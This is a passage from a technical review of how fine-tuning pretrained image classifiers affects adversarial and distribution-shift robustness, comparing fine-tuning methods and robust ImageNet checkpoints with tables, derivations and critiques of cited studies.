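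Jiaming Zhang and colleagues attribute the vulnerability of fine-tuned models to the ImageNet weights, whereas Li and colleagues attribute it to the new data. Both explanations could be right. Li and colleagues trained no models from scratch, so their curves show how robustness changes during fine-tuning but not whether starting from the ImageNet weights lowered it. They suggest tracking attacks on both ImageNet images and the new images, which might separate the two causes.

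It is also unclear whether the pattern holds for very large datasets. On Places365, which has about 1.8 million images, Li and colleagues reached only about 50% clean accuracy and 5% robust accuracy, and they drew no conclusion about the trend.

### Comparing methods by the area under the frontier

Each saved model has a clean accuracy and a robust accuracy. To compare methods, Li and colleagues kept only the models on the Pareto frontier, meaning those that no other model beats on both measures. They then computed the area under this frontier. Suppose a method produces models with clean and robust accuracies of 60% and 25%, 80% and 20%, 90% and 10%, and 75% and 15%. The last one drops out, because the 80% model is better on both. If the frontier is drawn as steps, the area is

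$$0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.10 \times 0.80 + 0.05 \times 0.60 = 0.20.$$

A larger area means the method offers better combinations of the two accuracies. The table gives the areas for all seven methods and the share of weights each one trains. CUB-200 contains 200 bird species, and Stanford Dogs contains 120 dog breeds.

| Method | Weights trained (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 | Stanford Dogs |
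|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BitFit | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Adapter | 2.03 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| LoRA | 1.19 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Compacter | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| Linear probing | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

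BitFit comes first on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and Compacter comes first on the other three datasets. BitFit's area is larger than the average of the seven methods by 81.5% on CIFAR-10 and 75% on CIFAR-100. Compacter's is larger than the average by 24% on Caltech-256, 34.6% on CUB-200 and 57.5% on Stanford Dogs. The paper's text swaps some of these figures and gives 57.5% for Compacter on Caltech-256, where it leads BitFit by only 0.01.

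Li and colleagues conclude that methods acting on the attention layers strike a better balance on complex tasks than methods that change little of the network, such as BitFit, or all of it. Their table only partly supports this. BitFit is first or second on all five datasets, while Adapter, which acts around the attention layers, has the smallest area on Caltech-256 and CUB-200. Full fine-tuning beats Adapter on both and Compacter on CIFAR-10. Linear probing has a smaller area than full fine-tuning on every dataset, so freezing the backbone did not preserve robustness.

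The learning rate listed for linear probing is at most 0.00001 in the attack experiments but up to 0.001 in the distribution-shift experiments. This gap is more likely a misprint than a real difference, because it also appears for BitFit, which still reached about 90% on Caltech-256 within 1,000 steps. If the lower rate was really used, the final layer was probably undertrained, and linear probing may have been at a disadvantage in these tests.

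The absolute areas are also hard to reconcile with the training curves. Since clean accuracy can't exceed 100%, BitFit's area of 0.33 on Caltech-256 requires a robust accuracy of at least 33% at some point, but the curves peak near 25%. The frontiers may combine several training runs, or Li and colleagues may have rescaled the axes. Either way, the areas are more useful for ranking methods than for predicting robust accuracy.

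A large area does not guarantee a useful model either. Li and colleagues note that BitFit's robustness peaks higher but also falls faster, and part of its area may come from early models whose clean accuracy is too low to use. A builder who needs 90% clean accuracy should compare the methods' robust accuracies at that level.

The shape of the frontier indicates how much early stopping could gain. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy stayed fairly stable while clean accuracy gained its last 2 points. On Caltech-256, CUB-200 and Stanford Dogs, robust accuracy fell sharply over the last 10 points of clean accuracy. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to task difficulty, since telling 200 bird species apart depends on finer detail than telling a ship from a frog. Imagenette resembles CIFAR-10 in having ten easily distinguished classes that the checkpoint was already trained on, so early stopping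 may gain little there. MNIST is unlike any of the five datasets, so its curve has to be measured.

### The toy model does not explain the ranking

Li and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument that updating more weights makes a model more vulnerable. It adapts the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with a mean of $\eta y$ for each of the $d$ weak features. The pre-trained classifier gives every weak feature the weight $1/d$ and ignores the one strong feature. Fine-tuning adds another $1/d$ to $k$ of the weights, so the score becomes

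$$s = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} x_i + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{k} x_i.$$

The mean of $y\,s$ is $\eta(k+d)/d$. Li and colleagues give its variance as $(k+d)/d^2$ and conclude that 99% accuracy requires

$$\eta \ge \frac{2.33}{\sqrt{k+d}}.$$

By this formula, a larger $k$ lets the classifier reach 99% with weaker features, which an attacker can reverse more easily. With full fine-tuning, $k = d$ and the bound falls to $2.33/\sqrt{2d}$.

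But with $k = d$, fine-tuning doubles every weight, which doubles the score without changing its sign. The classifier therefore gives the same answers as before, so the required $\eta$ must be $2.33/\sqrt{d}$, the same as for $k = 0$.

The error is in the variance. The formula treats the two sums as independent, although the $k$ features in the second sum also appear in the first. Each of these features has a total weight of $2/d$ and contributes $4/d^2$ to the variance. The other $d-k$ features contribute $1/d^2$ each, so

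$$\mathrm{Var}(s) = \frac{4k + (d-k)}{d^2} = \frac{d+3k}{d^2}, \qquad \eta \ge \frac{2.33\sqrt{d+3k}}{d+k}.$$

The corrected bound equals $2.33/\sqrt{d}$ at both $k = 0$ and $k = d$. Between these values it is higher by at most 6%, with the maximum at $k = d/3$. With $d = 10{,}000$, the original formula gives 0.0165 for full fine-tuning instead of the correct 0.0233. Features with a strength of only 0.0165 would yield about 95% accuracy.

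The toy model therefore gives no reason to expect that updating more weights reduces robustness. It also fixes the update in advance, so it cannot show which features a network learns during fine-tuning. The experimental results do not depend on the derivation. They also don't consistently improve or worsen with the number of trained weights, since linear probing trains the fewest and does worse than full fine-tuning, which trains them all.

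### Accuracy on unfamiliar styles follows clean accuracy

To measure robustness to distribution shift, Li and colleagues used DomainNet, which has 586,575 images in six styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, photographs and sketches. They fine-tuned each model on one style and tested it on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose along with ordinary accuracy, levelled off at a lower value, and declined only slightly late in training.

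The best accuracy on unfamiliar styles averaged about 61% for linear probing and 73% for full fine-tuning, with the other methods close to full fine-tuning. Models trained on photographs averaged 64%, compared with 72% for models trained on quick drawings. The two groups faced different tests, so this gap does not mean that drawings are better training material. Only the models trained on photographs had to recognise quick drawings, which may be the hardest style.

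Stopping fine-tuning when adversarial robustness peaks could give up some accuracy under distribution shift, because clean accuracy is still rising at that point. Another option is to train the final layer first and then all the weights, mainly to improve robustness to distribution shift.

In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues describe a persistent three-way trade-off between ordinary accuracy, accuracy under distribution shift and adversarial robustness in models trained on images paired with text. They argue that existing robust fine-tuning methods secure at most two of the three. Different starting points may explain why this result differs from Li and colleagues'. A model trained on images and text can often classify new categories in many styles before any fine-tuning, and fine-tuning can weaken that ability. Li and colleagues' ViT-Base models began with a random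 final layer, so their accuracy could only rise at first.

### Whether a checkpoint's weakness predicts the new model's

In *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025) tested whether a checkpoint's robustness on ImageNet predicts the robustness of the fine-tuned model. If it did, a builder could choose a checkpoint without fine-tuning several. They compared eight ResNet-50 checkpoints. One came from ordinary training with labels, and seven came from self-supervised methods, which learn from unlabelled images, for instance by giving similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. They adapted each checkpoint to nine datasets and ran 34 attacks, of which 18 computed a separate perturbation for each image and 16 used universal perturbations.

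Vulnerability here means the share of clean accuracy that the attacks removed. After linear probing, the eight models ranked in nearly the same order of vulnerability as on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical order). After full fine-tuning, the correlation was 0.88 for universal perturbations but only 0.12 for attacks computed separately for each image.

With only eight models, a measured correlation of 0.12 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. However, the individual results suggest that the ranking can change completely. Under FGSM at a budget of 0.25 (probably in grey levels), the checkpoint trained with labels gave the most accurate linear probe on CIFAR-10, at 42.8%. The least accurate, at 19.4%, came from SwAV, a self-supervised method that sorts images into clusters. After full fine-tuning, SwAV was the best of the eight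 at 79.9%, and the checkpoint trained with labels was the worst at 62.3%.

FGSM is a weak basis for such a ranking. For seven of the eight linear probes on CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM was higher at a budget of 1 than at 0.25, which suggests that the attack overshoots. PGD at a budget of 1 reduced accuracy to almost zero. At a budget of 0.25, however, the same linear probes ranked first and last under 20-step PGD as under FGSM.

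Full fine-tuning reduced the average loss under per-image attacks from 60% to 49%, and under universal perturbations from 49% to 43%. These averages mix very weak and very strong attacks. On ImageNet, changing a single pixel hardly affected any model, while one of the stronger attacks reduced the accuracy of all eight to zero. Even so, the direction agrees with the results of Li and colleagues for a different architecture, where full fine-tuning also left models less vulnerable than linear probing did.

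Çağatan and colleagues suggest that a linear layer on a frozen backbone amplifies disturbances in the features, whereas full fine-tuning lets the network stabilise its predictions. They calculated two ratios of how much FGSM changed the class scores to how much it changed the features, one for direction and one for length. Together, the ratios accounted for 56% to 85% of the variation in accuracy losses after linear probing, and for 5% to 52% after full fine-tuning. The explanation is tentative because, with two ratios and only eight models, chance would account for about 29% of the variation on average.

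Someone who plans to use linear probing can therefore compare the robustness of checkpoints by attacking them on ImageNet. With full fine-tuning, only an attack on the fine-tuned model itself gives a useful measure of its robustness. The choice of checkpoint still matters in both cases, because vulnerability to universal perturbations seems to persist after either kind of training.

### Saving, attacking and selecting checkpoints

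Because of the early peak, the usual routine of keeping the model with the highest validation accuracy needs to change. The procedure below applies to Imagenette with the clean split and to any dataset of similar size.

1. Set aside about 1,000 of the 12,894 non-test images for choosing a model. Li and colleagues tracked robustness on test images, which is fine for studying a trend but makes the selected model look better than it is.
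2. Save the model every 50 steps during the first three passes over the data, and about once per pass after that. With batches of 64 images, three passes take roughly 560 steps and give 11 saved models. The peak may come earlier or later than step 400, because it depends on the batch size and learning rate.
3. Attack every saved model with the same 15-step PGD on the 1,000 images. For the first 11 models this takes about 165,000 gradient computations, between four and five times as many as the three passes of training. A budget of one grey level is a reasonable start, but it needs lowering if every model scores near zero.
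4. Plot clean against robust accuracy and discard every model that another one beats on both. Then set the lowest acceptable clean accuracy and take the most robust model above it.
5. Run AutoAttack on the two or three best candidates, choose one, and measure its clean and robust accuracy once on the test images.

Setting the minimum clean accuracy before looking at the results prevents a poor classifier from being chosen for its robustness alone. At 20% robust accuracy, 1,000 images give a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so small differences between neighbouring checkpoints are weak evidence that one is better. The highest of 11 noisy scores is also likely to overestimate that checkpoint's true robust accuracy, so the last step needs fresh images.

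In a ResNet, very early checkpoints can score poorly because the running averages in batch normalization may still reflect ImageNet data. A comparison with a from-scratch model is fair only if the same rule is used to choose both checkpoints, since the from-scratch model may also have been more robust earlier in its training.

The procedure is worth running for at least two methods, such as full fine-tuning and BitFit, because the best method varied between datasets and Li and colleagues tested only one architecture. Their ranking also applies only to ordinary training. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning uses adversarial examples, LoRA-based methods are less robust than updating all the weights, and the gap grows with the complexity of the dataset. Training fewer weights also saves less time in adversarial fine-tuning. In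 *Are Fast Methods Stable in Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning?* (2025), linear probing was 39% faster than full fine-tuning with single-step adversarial examples but only 11% faster with PGD, because computing the attacks took up most of the training time.

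## Starting from an adversarially trained ImageNet network

A developer can keep the same fine-tuning procedure but start from a robust checkpoint, which has the same architecture as an ordinary one but was trained on adversarial versions of ImageNet images. Fine-tuning then uses only clean images from the new task and takes no more computation than usual. Researchers have claimed that classifiers fine-tuned from robust checkpoints withstand attacks, and that they have higher clean accuracy. These claims need separate evidence, and the main study of clean accuracy did not measure whether its fine-tuned models resisted attacks.

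### How a final layer can inherit robustness

In linear probing, an attacker can change the class scores only by changing the features $f(x)$. The scores are $W f(x)$, where $W$ is the weight matrix of the final layer, with one row per class. If a perturbation moves the features by some distance, each score changes by at most that distance times the length of the class's row in $W$. The cross-entropy loss changes by at most twice the largest change in any score.

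Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, turned this chain of limits into a bound. For $n$ images drawn at random, it holds with probability at least $1-\rho$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; C_1\,R(W)\,S + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\rho)}{2n}}, \qquad S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|f(x_i+\delta)-f(x_i)\|_2 .$$

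Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the expected clean loss and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the expected loss under the worst attack within the budget. $R(W)$ is the length of the longest row of $W$, $C_1$ is 2 for cross-entropy, and $C_2$ is the largest value the loss can take. The adversarial sensitivity score $S$ is the largest distance an attacker can move an image's features, averaged over the images. The last term accounts for the random choice of images. It is 0.61 with 500 images, a maximum loss of 10 and 95% confidence.

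The bound assumes that the loss has a maximum and that the network is fixed before the images are sampled, so $S$ should come from held-out images. It also assumes that $S$ contains the true maxima. PGD may find smaller values, so a bound calculated from PGD results is not guaranteed to hold.

For example, suppose a two-class network gives an image the features $(3,\ 1)$, and the rows of $W$ are $(1,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 1)$. The scores are 3 and 1, the first class is correct, and the loss is 0.13. If an attacker can move the features by a distance of 1, the bound (without the sampling term) allows the loss to rise by up to $2 \times 1 \times 1 = 2$. The most harmful move changes the features to $(2.29,\ 1.71)$ and raises the loss by only about 0.3.

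Nern and colleagues also prove a condition for single images. With $z$ for the scores and $y$ for the predicted class, no perturbation within the budget can change the prediction if

$$\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_2 \;\le\; \min_{j\neq y}\frac{z_y - z_j}{\|W_y - W_j\|_2}.$$

In the example, the right-hand side is $2/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$, so moving the features by 1 cannot change the answer, but moving them by 1.5 can change it if the attacker can push them towards $(1.94,\ 2.06)$. An image that fails the condition may still be safe, because the attacker may not be able to move its features in the harmful direction.

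To test the theory, Nern and colleagues trained new final layers on two robust checkpoints, one from CIFAR-100 and one from ImageNet. The new tasks were CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (28-pixel grey images of clothing) and Intel Image (photographs of six kinds of scene). For CIFAR-10 on CIFAR-100 features, the longest row was 4.4 and $S$ was 0.98, which gives a bound of 8.6, but the loss rose by 0.74. In all six combinations, the bound was between 12 and 55 times the observed rise. Since guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3, a bound of 8.6 does not rule out complete failure. The condition for single images was more informative. On the same task, 13.4% of images met it, and all of these withstood the attack. Of all images, 42.2% withstood it.

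The sensitivity score is more useful as a warning, because it does not require labels or a trained final layer. For the robust ImageNet checkpoint, the score was 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on Intel Image, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST. The robust accuracy of the linear probes fell as the score rose, from 85.3% on Intel Image to 15.8% on CIFAR-10 and zero on Fashion-MNIST. Scores from different checkpoints are not comparable, because their features may be on different scales.

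### Frozen robust backbones

In *Adversarially Robust Transfer Learning*, Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues (2019) studied which parts of a network make it robust. They took networks adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, reset the last few of their 17 blocks, and retrained those blocks on clean images from the same dataset. Robustness rose slightly when they retrained only the last one or two blocks, but dropped suddenly when they retrained more.

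They then trained only a new final layer on new datasets. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean images and under a 20-step PGD attack, for both ordinary and robust checkpoints.

| Source | Target | Budget | Ordinary: clean | Ordinary: PGD | Robust: clean | Robust: PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 5/255 | 90.49 | 0.01 | 88.33 | 22.66 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | 5/255 | 72.84 | 0.05 | 68.88 | 15.21 |
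| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 83.05 | 0.00 | 72.05 | 17.70 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 49.66 | 0.00 | 41.59 | 11.63 |

The robust ImageNet network, a ResNet-50, had about 27% accuracy on ImageNet under the same attack, so the CIFAR-10 classifier kept most of that accuracy. Classifiers fine-tuned from the ordinary checkpoints had slightly higher clean accuracy but no robustness at these attack budgets.

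Inherited robustness is modest compared with what adversarial training on the target task can achieve. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues was far more accurate, on clean images and under PGD at 8/255, than the final layer trained on robust CIFAR-100 features. But the frozen backbone does better when labels are scarce. On small subsets of CIFAR-100, Shafahi and colleagues got higher clean and robust accuracy by training a new final layer on a robust ImageNet backbone than by fine-tuning on adversarial examples, the approach of Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019). With more images per class, fine-tuning on adversarial examples gave more robustness.

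The results for CIFAR-10 on robust ImageNet features are hard to reconcile. Shafahi and colleagues measured 22.66% robust accuracy at a budget of 5/255, whereas Nern and colleagues measured 15.8% at only 1/255. The former enlarged the images to 224 pixels and the latter to 256. The results could differ because of the checkpoints, or because one attack changed the small image and the other the enlarged one. Neither group used AutoAttack, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

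Replacing the final layer with several layers can produce false robustness. On an ordinary ImageNet backbone, PGD accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from zero with no hidden layers to 6.61% with five. Shafahi and colleagues suspected vanishing gradients and switched the attack to the Carlini-Wagner loss, which uses the scores directly. Accuracy fell back to zero. With a robust backbone, the network kept its accuracy under the same attack as they added layers, but the extra layers did not improve accuracy on clean test images.

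A classifier's robustness depends on its final layer as well as its features. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) re-examined the hypothesis that robust networks trained on the same task become nearly alike. On ImageNet, features became more similar as the training budget increased, but predictions agreed less, so two robust checkpoints with similar features are not interchangeable. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on 100 ImageNet classes, similarity on ordinary images did not rise consistently. Klabunde and colleagues then trained new final layers on the features of the most robust ImageNet networks, using clean ImageNet images. The new classifiers agreed with each other more often than the original ones did, but they lost some clean accuracy and some robustness. Ordinary retraining of the final layer can therefore reduce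 robustness even when the dataset stays the same.

In the bachelor thesis *Transfer Learning of Robustness for Image Classification Neural Networks* (Leiden University), Wünsch (2026) started from networks adversarially trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Wünsch retrained their last layers on clean images from EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes) and CIFAR-100, varying how many layers to retrain. The new models kept about 66% of the robustness, measured as the median size of the smallest perturbation with which PGD changes the answer. This figure is not comparable with a robust accuracy. Retraining was roughly 10 to 250 times faster than adversarial training from scratch, but it requires an existing robust source network. The MNIST source networks had learned to withstand large changes to pen strokes, with a budget of 0.3, while ImageNet checkpoints are trained on photographs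 with far smaller budgets.

### Full fine-tuning can erase the robustness or add to it

Nern and colleagues compared linear probing (training only the final layer), full fine-tuning (training the whole network), and linear probing followed by full fine-tuning. Each table cell gives clean and robust accuracy in per cent. The attack budget was 8/255 for the CIFAR-100 checkpoint and 1/255 for the ImageNet checkpoint.

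| Checkpoint | Target | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Probing, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 70.9 / 42.2 | 94.2 / 3.9 | 93.9 / 1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fashion-MNIST | 84.0 / 56.2 | 95.1 / 40.0 | 95.0 / 36.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Intel Image | 78.5 / 56.8 | 90.1 / 7.5 | 89.2 / 27.1 |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 92.4 / 15.8 | 98.6 / 38.4 | 98.5 / 44.5 |
| ImageNet | Fashion-MNIST | 87.2 / 0.0 | 95.7 / 63.5 | 95.6 / 73.9 |
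| ImageNet | Intel Image | 91.2 / 85.3 | 93.9 / 85.8 | 93.9 / 85.9 |

Full fine-tuning destroyed most of the robustness on CIFAR-10 and Intel Image when it started from the CIFAR-100 checkpoint, but it produced more robust classifiers than linear probing did when it started from the ImageNet checkpoint and the images were small ones that had been enlarged. It raised the CIFAR-100 backbone's sensitivity score from 0.98 to 8.93 on CIFAR-10, but lowered the ImageNet backbone's score from 53.2 to 9.0 on Fashion-MNIST. The frozen ImageNet features were very unstable on the enlarged clothing images, so there was little robustness for fine-tuning to destroy.

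The two checkpoints can't be compared directly because their budgets differ eightfold. The table also omits ordinary checkpoints, so it doesn't show how much of the 73.9% on Fashion-MNIST comes from the robust weights. MNIST digits are small, grey and enlarged, like the Fashion-MNIST images, so for them these results favour full fine-tuning over a frozen ImageNet backbone. The choice of method may matter less on photographs such as Imagenette's, as it did on Intel Image, at least at a budget of one grey level.

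Shafahi and colleagues tried to keep the robustness during full fine-tuning with a method called learning without forgetting. It adds a penalty to the usual loss when the features drift away from those of the robust checkpoint:

$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_g}\; L\big(g(f(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\,\|f(x)-f_0(x)\|_2 .$$

$f_0$ is the frozen robust backbone and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. They trained only the final layer for 10,000 steps, then all the weights for another 10,000, while leaving the batch normalization parameters unchanged. To save time, they computed $f_0(x)$ once for every training image, so they could not use random crops or mirror images. The results for a robust CIFAR-100 network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 are as follows.

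| Penalty $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy at 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.001 | 86.2 | 4.7 |
| 0.0025 | 81.9 | 15.4 |
| 0.005 | 79.4 | 17.6 |
| 0.01 | 77.7 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 73.4 | 18.6 |
| Frozen backbone | 72.1 | 17.7 |

Fine-tuning with the weakest penalty, which is almost plain fine-tuning, removed nearly all the robustness. With $\lambda = 0.005$, the model was as robust as with a frozen backbone and 7.3 points more accurate on clean images. However, the penalty compares features only on clean images. Two backbones could produce the same features on all of these images and still produce different ones under attack, so the method does not guarantee robustness. Shafahi and colleagues tested it only with source models trained on CIFAR, not with an ImageNet checkpoint.

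### Effects on clean accuracy

*Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) tests whether starting from a robust checkpoint improves accuracy on clean images of the new task. Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ImageNet itself. The paper's ordinary ResNet-50 reached 75.80%, and the one adversarially trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 reached 62.83%. Kornblith and colleagues had found that more accurate ImageNet networks make better starting points, so one might expect robust checkpoints to do worse.

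They did slightly better on most of the 12 datasets. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for eight of these, using the best architecture and, for the robust checkpoints, the best training budget.

| Dataset | Linear probing: ordinary | Linear probing: robust | Full fine-tuning: ordinary | Full fine-tuning: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.29 | 95.50 | 97.72 | 98.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | 60.08 | 81.16 | 86.20 | 89.22 |
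| Caltech-256 | 82.87 | 85.16 | 86.54 | 87.92 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 56.02 | 58.80 | 63.90 | 64.97 |
| Aircraft | 38.52 | 44.24 | 86.19 | 86.26 |
| Stanford Cars | 44.54 | 51.35 | 91.37 | 91.37 |
| Pets | 91.92 | 92.08 | 94.43 | 94.36 |
| Flowers | 91.83 | 92.05 | 97.13 | 96.94 |

After full fine-tuning, the robust checkpoints were better by a statistically significant margin on eight of the 12 datasets, and the other four comparisons were inconclusive. According to Salman and colleagues, a parallel study by Utrera and colleagues, *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020), reached similar conclusions. That study also varied the training time and dataset size.

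The large gains in linear probing are probably partly due to weak baselines. With an ordinary ResNet-50, Salman and colleagues obtained 79.6% on CIFAR-10 and 37.3% on Aircraft. Kornblith and colleagues obtained 91.8% and 58.5% with the same architecture, and Shafahi and colleagues obtained 90.5% on CIFAR-10. Salman and colleagues reported a 14-point gain from the robust checkpoint on CIFAR-10, but Shafahi and colleagues found it slightly worse than the ordinary one. Salman and colleagues also did not freeze the running averages of batch normalization, so the features in their probes were not completely fixed.

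Some of the smaller gains after full fine-tuning may not come from robustness either. When the training budget went from zero to 0.01, the widest network, a ResNet-50 with four times the usual width, improved from 63.72% to 64.89% on SUN397, slightly more than the whole gain in the table. But an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.01, spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel colour image, is less than a hundredth of a grey level per value. The same step changed the accuracy of the three narrower networks by at most 0.43 points, in either direction. The widest network's ordinary checkpoint may have turned out worse than its neighbours by chance. The gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more convincing, because they appear in all four architectures and grow over a wide range of budgets.

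The best perturbation budget for adversarial training depends mostly on how much fine detail the task requires. The table lists clean accuracies for ResNet-50 with linear probing. For the last row, Salman and colleagues shrank the Pets photographs to 32 pixels and enlarged them again.

| $\ell_2$ training budget | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, original classifier | 75.80 | 74.78 | 73.16 | 70.43 | 62.83 | 56.13 |
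| CIFAR-10 | 79.61 | 85.35 | 91.10 | 92.86 | 94.77 | 94.16 |
| Pets | 90.92 | 91.05 | 89.57 | 87.84 | 82.54 | 76.69 |
| Pets, shrunk to 32 pixels | 53.98 | 59.58 | 69.31 | 70.16 | 69.43 | 64.37 |

A network trained to be insensitive to small changes may also be insensitive to the markings that separate two breeds. Enlarging a small image turns each original pixel into a block of pixels, so the differences between classes are large enough for the network to detect. Full fine-tuning shows the same pattern more weakly. Raising the budget from zero to 5 increased ResNet-50's accuracy from 97.20% to 98.15% on CIFAR-10 and reduced it from 93.49% to 88.13% on Pets.

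### Finding a checkpoint and choosing its budget

Salman and colleagues published their ImageNet networks in Microsoft's GitHub repository "robust-models-transfer", and Klabunde and colleagues were still using them in 2025. The collection includes ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and two wider versions of ResNet-50, each trained with nine $\ell_2$ budgets from 0.01 to 5. All but the widest also come in versions trained with $\ell_\infty$ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. RobustBench is another source, and Nern and colleagues took both their checkpoints from it. Measuring accuracy on some ImageNet validation images is a useful check after downloading a checkpoint. A ResNet-50 trained with an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 should score about 63%, and a result near 76% would suggest that the file contains ordinary weights.

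If clean accuracy is the only aim, budgets of 1 to 3 are a sensible start for MNIST digits, by analogy with CIFAR. For full-size Imagenette photographs, budgets of 0.5 or less are safer, and the comparison should include the ordinary checkpoint. Salman and colleagues found that, among six architectures trained with a budget of 3, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were nearly always more accurate on CIFAR-10, so the more accurate of two checkpoints with the same budget is the better first choice.

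If the aim is to withstand attacks, the checkpoint's training budget should be at least as large as the expected attack's, in the same norm where possible. On 224-pixel colour images, an $\ell_2$ budget of 3 includes every perturbation that changes no value by more than about 2/255, because $3/\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.0077$. The same budget offers much less for enlarged MNIST digits, where a perturbation of length 3 at the network's input corresponds to one of only 0.22 on the original 28-pixel image. A larger training budget also lowers accuracy. ResNet-50 reached 69.10% on ImageNet with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255 and 54.53% with 8/255.

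Before linear probing, practitioners can compute the sensitivity score on a few hundred unlabelled images from the new task and the same number from ImageNet. The attack used to compute the score must start from a randomly perturbed image, because the squared feature distance has zero gradient at the unperturbed one. A score many times higher on the new images, as with Fashion-MNIST, is a reason not to freeze the backbone. The score predicts little about robustness after full fine-tuning, so measuring that requires attacking the fine-tuned model itself and, for comparison, a model fine-tuned from an ordinary checkpoint.

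## Adding adversarial training to the fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can use adversarial training, with attacks on the new task's images. A developer can start from an ordinary or a robust checkpoint, and the attacks multiply the computation in both cases. Shafahi and colleagues point out that robustness suffers when the training set is small, and a small training set is the usual reason for fine-tuning.

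### Ordinary and robust checkpoints, with and without attacks

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 in all four combinations of checkpoint and fine-tuning. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under ten-step PGD, both in per cent.

| Dataset | Checkpoint | Ordinary fine-tuning | Adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.54 / 1.34 | 80.68 / 74.53 |
| CIFAR-10 | Robust | 95.78 / 66.10 | 90.88 / 86.93 |
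| Alphabet | Ordinary | 99.94 / 2.90 | 99.92 / 99.79 |
| Alphabet | Robust | 99.94 / 99.31 | 99.88 / 99.83 |
| Pets | Ordinary | 89.78 / 15.70 | 40.28 / 31.56 |
| Pets | Robust | 86.02 / 75.44 | 71.52 / 64.49 |

On CIFAR-10, starting from a robust checkpoint or fine-tuning adversarially removes most of the vulnerability, and doing both removes more. Adversarial fine-tuning lowers clean accuracy by 14.9 points when it starts from an ordinary checkpoint, but by only 4.9 points when it starts from a robust one. On Alphabet, every defence works almost perfectly and barely lowers clean accuracy. The ordinary from-scratch model already kept 99.92% there, so the defences only restore the robustness lost by starting from ImageNet weights.

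Adding adversarial fine-tuning to the robust checkpoint lowered robust accuracy by 11 points on Pets, and also lowered it on Flowers and on NICO, another set of photographs. On all three datasets, a larger share of the model's correct answers survived the attack (90% instead of 88% on Pets), but it gave fewer correct answers before the attack. Adversarially fine-tuning the ordinary checkpoint on Pets did worse than ordinary training from scratch on both measures, although the from-scratch model's 40.23% under PGD fell to 5.61% under AutoAttack.

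The attack budget is 0.5, most likely half a grey level, and the results for the defences come only from PGD attacks. These results show that the inherited sensitivity to tiny changes can be corrected, but they are little evidence of robustness to an attacker with a budget of 8/255.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a defence of their own, which starts from a robust checkpoint and penalises steep features during fine-tuning:

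$$\min_{\theta_f,\,\theta_g}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L\big(g(f(x_i)),\,y_i\big) + \lambda\cdot\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Lip}(x_i).$$

The first term is the usual loss on clean images. The second is the average local Lipschitz value, so the training code still has to search for the perturbation that changes each image's features most. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning with both terms gave 95.62% clean and 88.63% robust accuracy, better than adversarial training at both stages. It was the most robust method on five of the seven datasets, but adversarial training at both stages was more robust on Cars and Food, by 5.6 and 10.6 points.

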